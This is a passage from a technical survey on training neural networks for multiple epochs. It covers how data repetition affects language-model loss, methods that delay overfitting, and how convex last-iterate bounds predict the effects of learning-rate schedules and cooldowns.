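Some networks overfit suddenly when the second epoch begins. *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (2022) describes this in models that predict whether a user will click on an advertisement. The paper's hypothesis is that the first layer, which turns each input into a vector, produces systematically different vectors for examples it has already trained on, and that the later layers quickly adapt to these vectors, which new examples do not share. The convex lower bound for two passes uses a related mechanism, in which the parameters encode the examples already used.

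### Repeated text in language models

Language models give the clearest comparison because they normally train for one epoch and researchers can measure what a second one adds. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters for up to 1,500 epochs. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 178 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for one epoch, and another of the same size trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs. The second model's validation loss was only 0.5% higher.

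They summarised the runs with a formula for the *effective* amount of data. If a model sees U unique tokens and then repeats them R times, training is about as good as one epoch on

U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

fresh tokens. Four epochs (R = 3) are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh data, and 16 epochs are worth 10.5. No number of repetitions is worth more than 16. The formula cannot describe a loss that rises, and it underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 epochs, some of which got worse midway through training.

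In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) also measured the rise. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and compared each with single-epoch runs of the same size. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens at every training length they tried. Over eight epochs, the average value of a repeated token fell to about 0.65 in runs with 300 training tokens per parameter, and to zero or below in runs with five. About a quarter of the repeated runs that had a comparison ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text.

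The cost of repetition, compared with the same amount of fresh text, followed a simple formula:

extra loss ≈ 0.02 · z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (epochs − 1) × parameters / unique tokens.

For a model with 300 million parameters trained on three billion unique tokens, four epochs add about 0.006 bits per byte and 16 epochs add about 0.03. Larger models therefore tolerate fewer epochs on a fixed corpus. In a separate set of runs, the epoch count with the lowest loss fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with two billion.

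Much smaller corpora lead to severe overfitting. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports on two models, with 134 and 336 million parameters, trained on only 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Their validation loss was lowest near the fifth epoch, at about 4.9, and rose to 7.8 and 7.6 by epoch 32. The second epoch helped even though the models had 18 or more parameters per token.

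How text repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong found that, with the same number of repeats, replaying each part of the corpus several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, far more than the increase the formula gives for 16 well-spread epochs. In the runs described in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeated documents made up 10% of the training tokens, and the loss on new text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats for every model size. Even a single epoch can therefore contain harmful repetition.

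Several methods delay the overfitting. Replacing some input tokens at random reduced the late rise in both Korean models, from 2.8 to 1.6 in the smaller one. Diffusion language models, which learn to reconstruct text from corrupted versions of it, effectively see a different version of each passage in every epoch. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that a billion-parameter model trained for 480 epochs on a billion tokens reached 56% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. Diffusion models also overfit, later with more unique data and earlier with more parameters. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) approximates the variation between epochs in ordinary language models by augmenting their training data.

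The validation loss is an imperfect guide to usefulness. For the diffusion models, performance on tasks usually began to worsen much later than the validation loss did. In the other direction, fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter Polish model in *PLLuM* (2025) gave the best results from the first-epoch checkpoint and the worst from the fourth, though the differences were small. Fine-tuning itself often uses several epochs. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports two for Olmo 3 and two to three for DeepSeek-R1.

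### Why the second epoch does not ruin language models

Language models show nothing like the second-pass collapse that Vansover-Hager and colleagues proved for the worst convex problem. This does not contradict their result, because a worst case need not be typical.

The number of parameters is not enough to explain the difference. Muennighoff and colleagues' largest model has one parameter for every five unique tokens. If a passage of 1,000 tokens counts as one example, the model has 200 parameters per example, not far below the 512 in the convex construction. That construction also relies on a part of the loss, common to all examples, that pushes w in a harmful direction, and next-token prediction has no obvious counterpart to this part.

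Least squares on hard problems is a better guide, because repeated examples there at first help about as much as new ones. This is consistent with a second epoch that helps nearly as much as fresh data and later epochs that help less and less. The ratio of parameters to data in Chai and Xiong's formula also resembles the term d/n in the worst-case bound for the ERM. But that bound does not depend on the number of epochs, and the formula is a fit to experiments that used neither SGD nor a convex loss.

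### Convex bounds and learning-rate schedules

The closest quantitative match between convex theory and large networks is in the learning-rate schedule. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compares a last-iterate bound by Defazio and colleagues, which holds for any schedule, with the loss curves of language models.

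Write the step size as γa(t), where a(t) is the shape of the schedule, between 0 and 1, and γ is the base learning rate. For a convex loss with gradients of length at most G and a start at distance D from w*, the expected excess risk of the last iterate is at most A/γ + γB, with

A = D² / (2 Σ a(t)),

B = (G²/2) · [ Σa(t)²/Σa(t) + Σ_{k<T} (a(k)/Σ_{t>k} a(t)) · (Σ_{t≥k} a(t)²/Σ_{t≥k} a(t)) ].

A measures how far the steps can move w, and the first term of B is the noise in an average of the iterates. The second term of B is the extra error from returning the last iterate instead of an average. This term grows logarithmically in T if the steps stay constant, but stays bounded if they shrink to zero. The base learning rate that minimises the bound is √(A/B), which gives a bound of 2√(AB).

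The table gives both for 50,000 steps, calculated from these formulas. "Cooldown" means the step size stays constant and then falls linearly to zero. Practitioners call this schedule warmup-stable-decay when it starts with a short warmup.

| Schedule | Best base rate, in units of D/(G√T) | Bound, in units of DG/√T |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| Cooldown over the last 20% | 0.51 | 2.2 |
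| Cosine decay | 0.97 | 2.1 |
| Linear decay from the start | 1.00 | 2.0 |

The general bound is not sharp, since Defazio and colleagues proved a bound of 1.0 in these units for linear decay. Its predictions still match what practitioners had found by trial and error. Cosine decay and a short cooldown do about equally well, the best base rate for cosine is about twice that for a short cooldown, and the best rate falls like 1/√T as runs get longer.

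The bound also changes over time much as validation loss does. With a 20% cooldown, it halves during the cooldown, from about 4.3 to 2.2. Validation loss curves show the same sudden drop, for example those of a Llama-type model with 210 million parameters trained with AdamW. When Schaipp and colleagues replaced the last-iterate bound with the standard bound for the best or average iterate, the resemblance disappeared.

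Schaipp and colleagues numerically computed worst-case convex problems for runs of 60 steps, and their lower bounds drop in the same way as the upper bound. The actual loss of gradient descent also drops this way on a non-smooth convex problem with two parameters, so the drop is not an artefact of the upper bound. It does depend on the gradients staying large, and mostly vanishes from the bound if G shrinks during the run.

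### Tuning real models with the bound

D and G are unknown for a real network, but the ratio between the best base learning rates of two schedules does not depend on them. Schaipp and colleagues used this in two experiments on models with 124 and 210 million parameters.

In the first case, they had tuned the base rate for a run of 50,000 steps and wanted to continue to 100,000 or 200,000 without starting again. The best rate for a longer run is smaller, and the bound suggests multiplying the rate by 0.525 after step 40,000 for the doubled run and by 0.375 for the quadrupled one. This lowered the final validation loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the old rate. They estimated that getting the same gain from longer training would take 6% more steps for the doubled run and about 7% more for the quadrupled one. Lengthening the cooldown of the doubled run to 60% instead gave a larger improvement.

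The second experiment tested the bound's prediction for transferring a learning rate from one schedule to another. According to the bound, a rate tuned for a schedule with a 20% cooldown should be multiplied by e^0.7, or about 2, for linear decay. Schaipp and colleagues trained the smaller model with four base rates γ and seven cooldown lengths, and fitted a curve of the form A/γ + Bγ + C for each length. The ratios between the fitted optima almost exactly matched the prediction. Linear decay reached a loss of 2.9535, and the best run with a 20% cooldown reached 2.9660.

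They repeated the comparison on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using SGD with momentum. The best learning rate for cosine decay was again about twice that for the short cooldown, and linear decay with the transferred rate performed better than the short cooldown. ResNet-50 was trained with many passes over the data, so overfitting may also affect the validation results.

### Why the match may hold, and its limits

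Schaipp and colleagues write that they have no explanation for why a convex theory describes these curves. One possibility they cite is that network losses are close enough to convex in the regions training reaches. The theorem is compatible with this explanation because w* may be any reference point, such as a nearby local minimum. Another possibility is that the match requires only that gradients do not vanish, whether because of kinks in the loss or noise between batches. The cooldown would then remove the noise floor that a constant step size usually leaves.

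The second possibility would make the agreement weaker evidence for the convex theorem than it looks, since many non-convex problems also have such a noise floor. Other convex models reproduce other features of training. In *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that one-pass SGD can learn classes in order of frequency, and that the combined effect of learning many classes this way is a loss curve that falls as a power of time, as in the scaling laws for linear regression.

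The bound leaves out much of what determines a network's loss. Its predictions concern the shape of a schedule and ratios of learning rates, so one can stretch or shift the curve to fit the data. It cannot predict the final loss, compare two architectures or explain why AdamW trains language models better than SGD. Schaipp and colleagues proved a similar bound for mirror descent as a first step towards other optimisers. The match also requires training and test loss to agree, which limits it to runs of about one epoch. The models tested are small by current standards, and each point in the learning-rate grid is a single run.

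Least-squares theory predicts a different advantage for a cooldown over a constant step, which could be used to test the worst-case bound. The advantage is a factor of order √(log T) in the worst-case bound, but a power of T in the least-squares analysis by Colomban and colleagues. From 50,000 to 200,000 steps, the advantage of linear decay grows by about 5% in the worst-case bound and by about 26% in the least-squares analysis, with the eigenvalue exponent a = 2.5 and b = 1 used earlier. Measuring this in a network is difficult because the advantage is a ratio of excess losses, and nobody knows the minimum loss to subtract.
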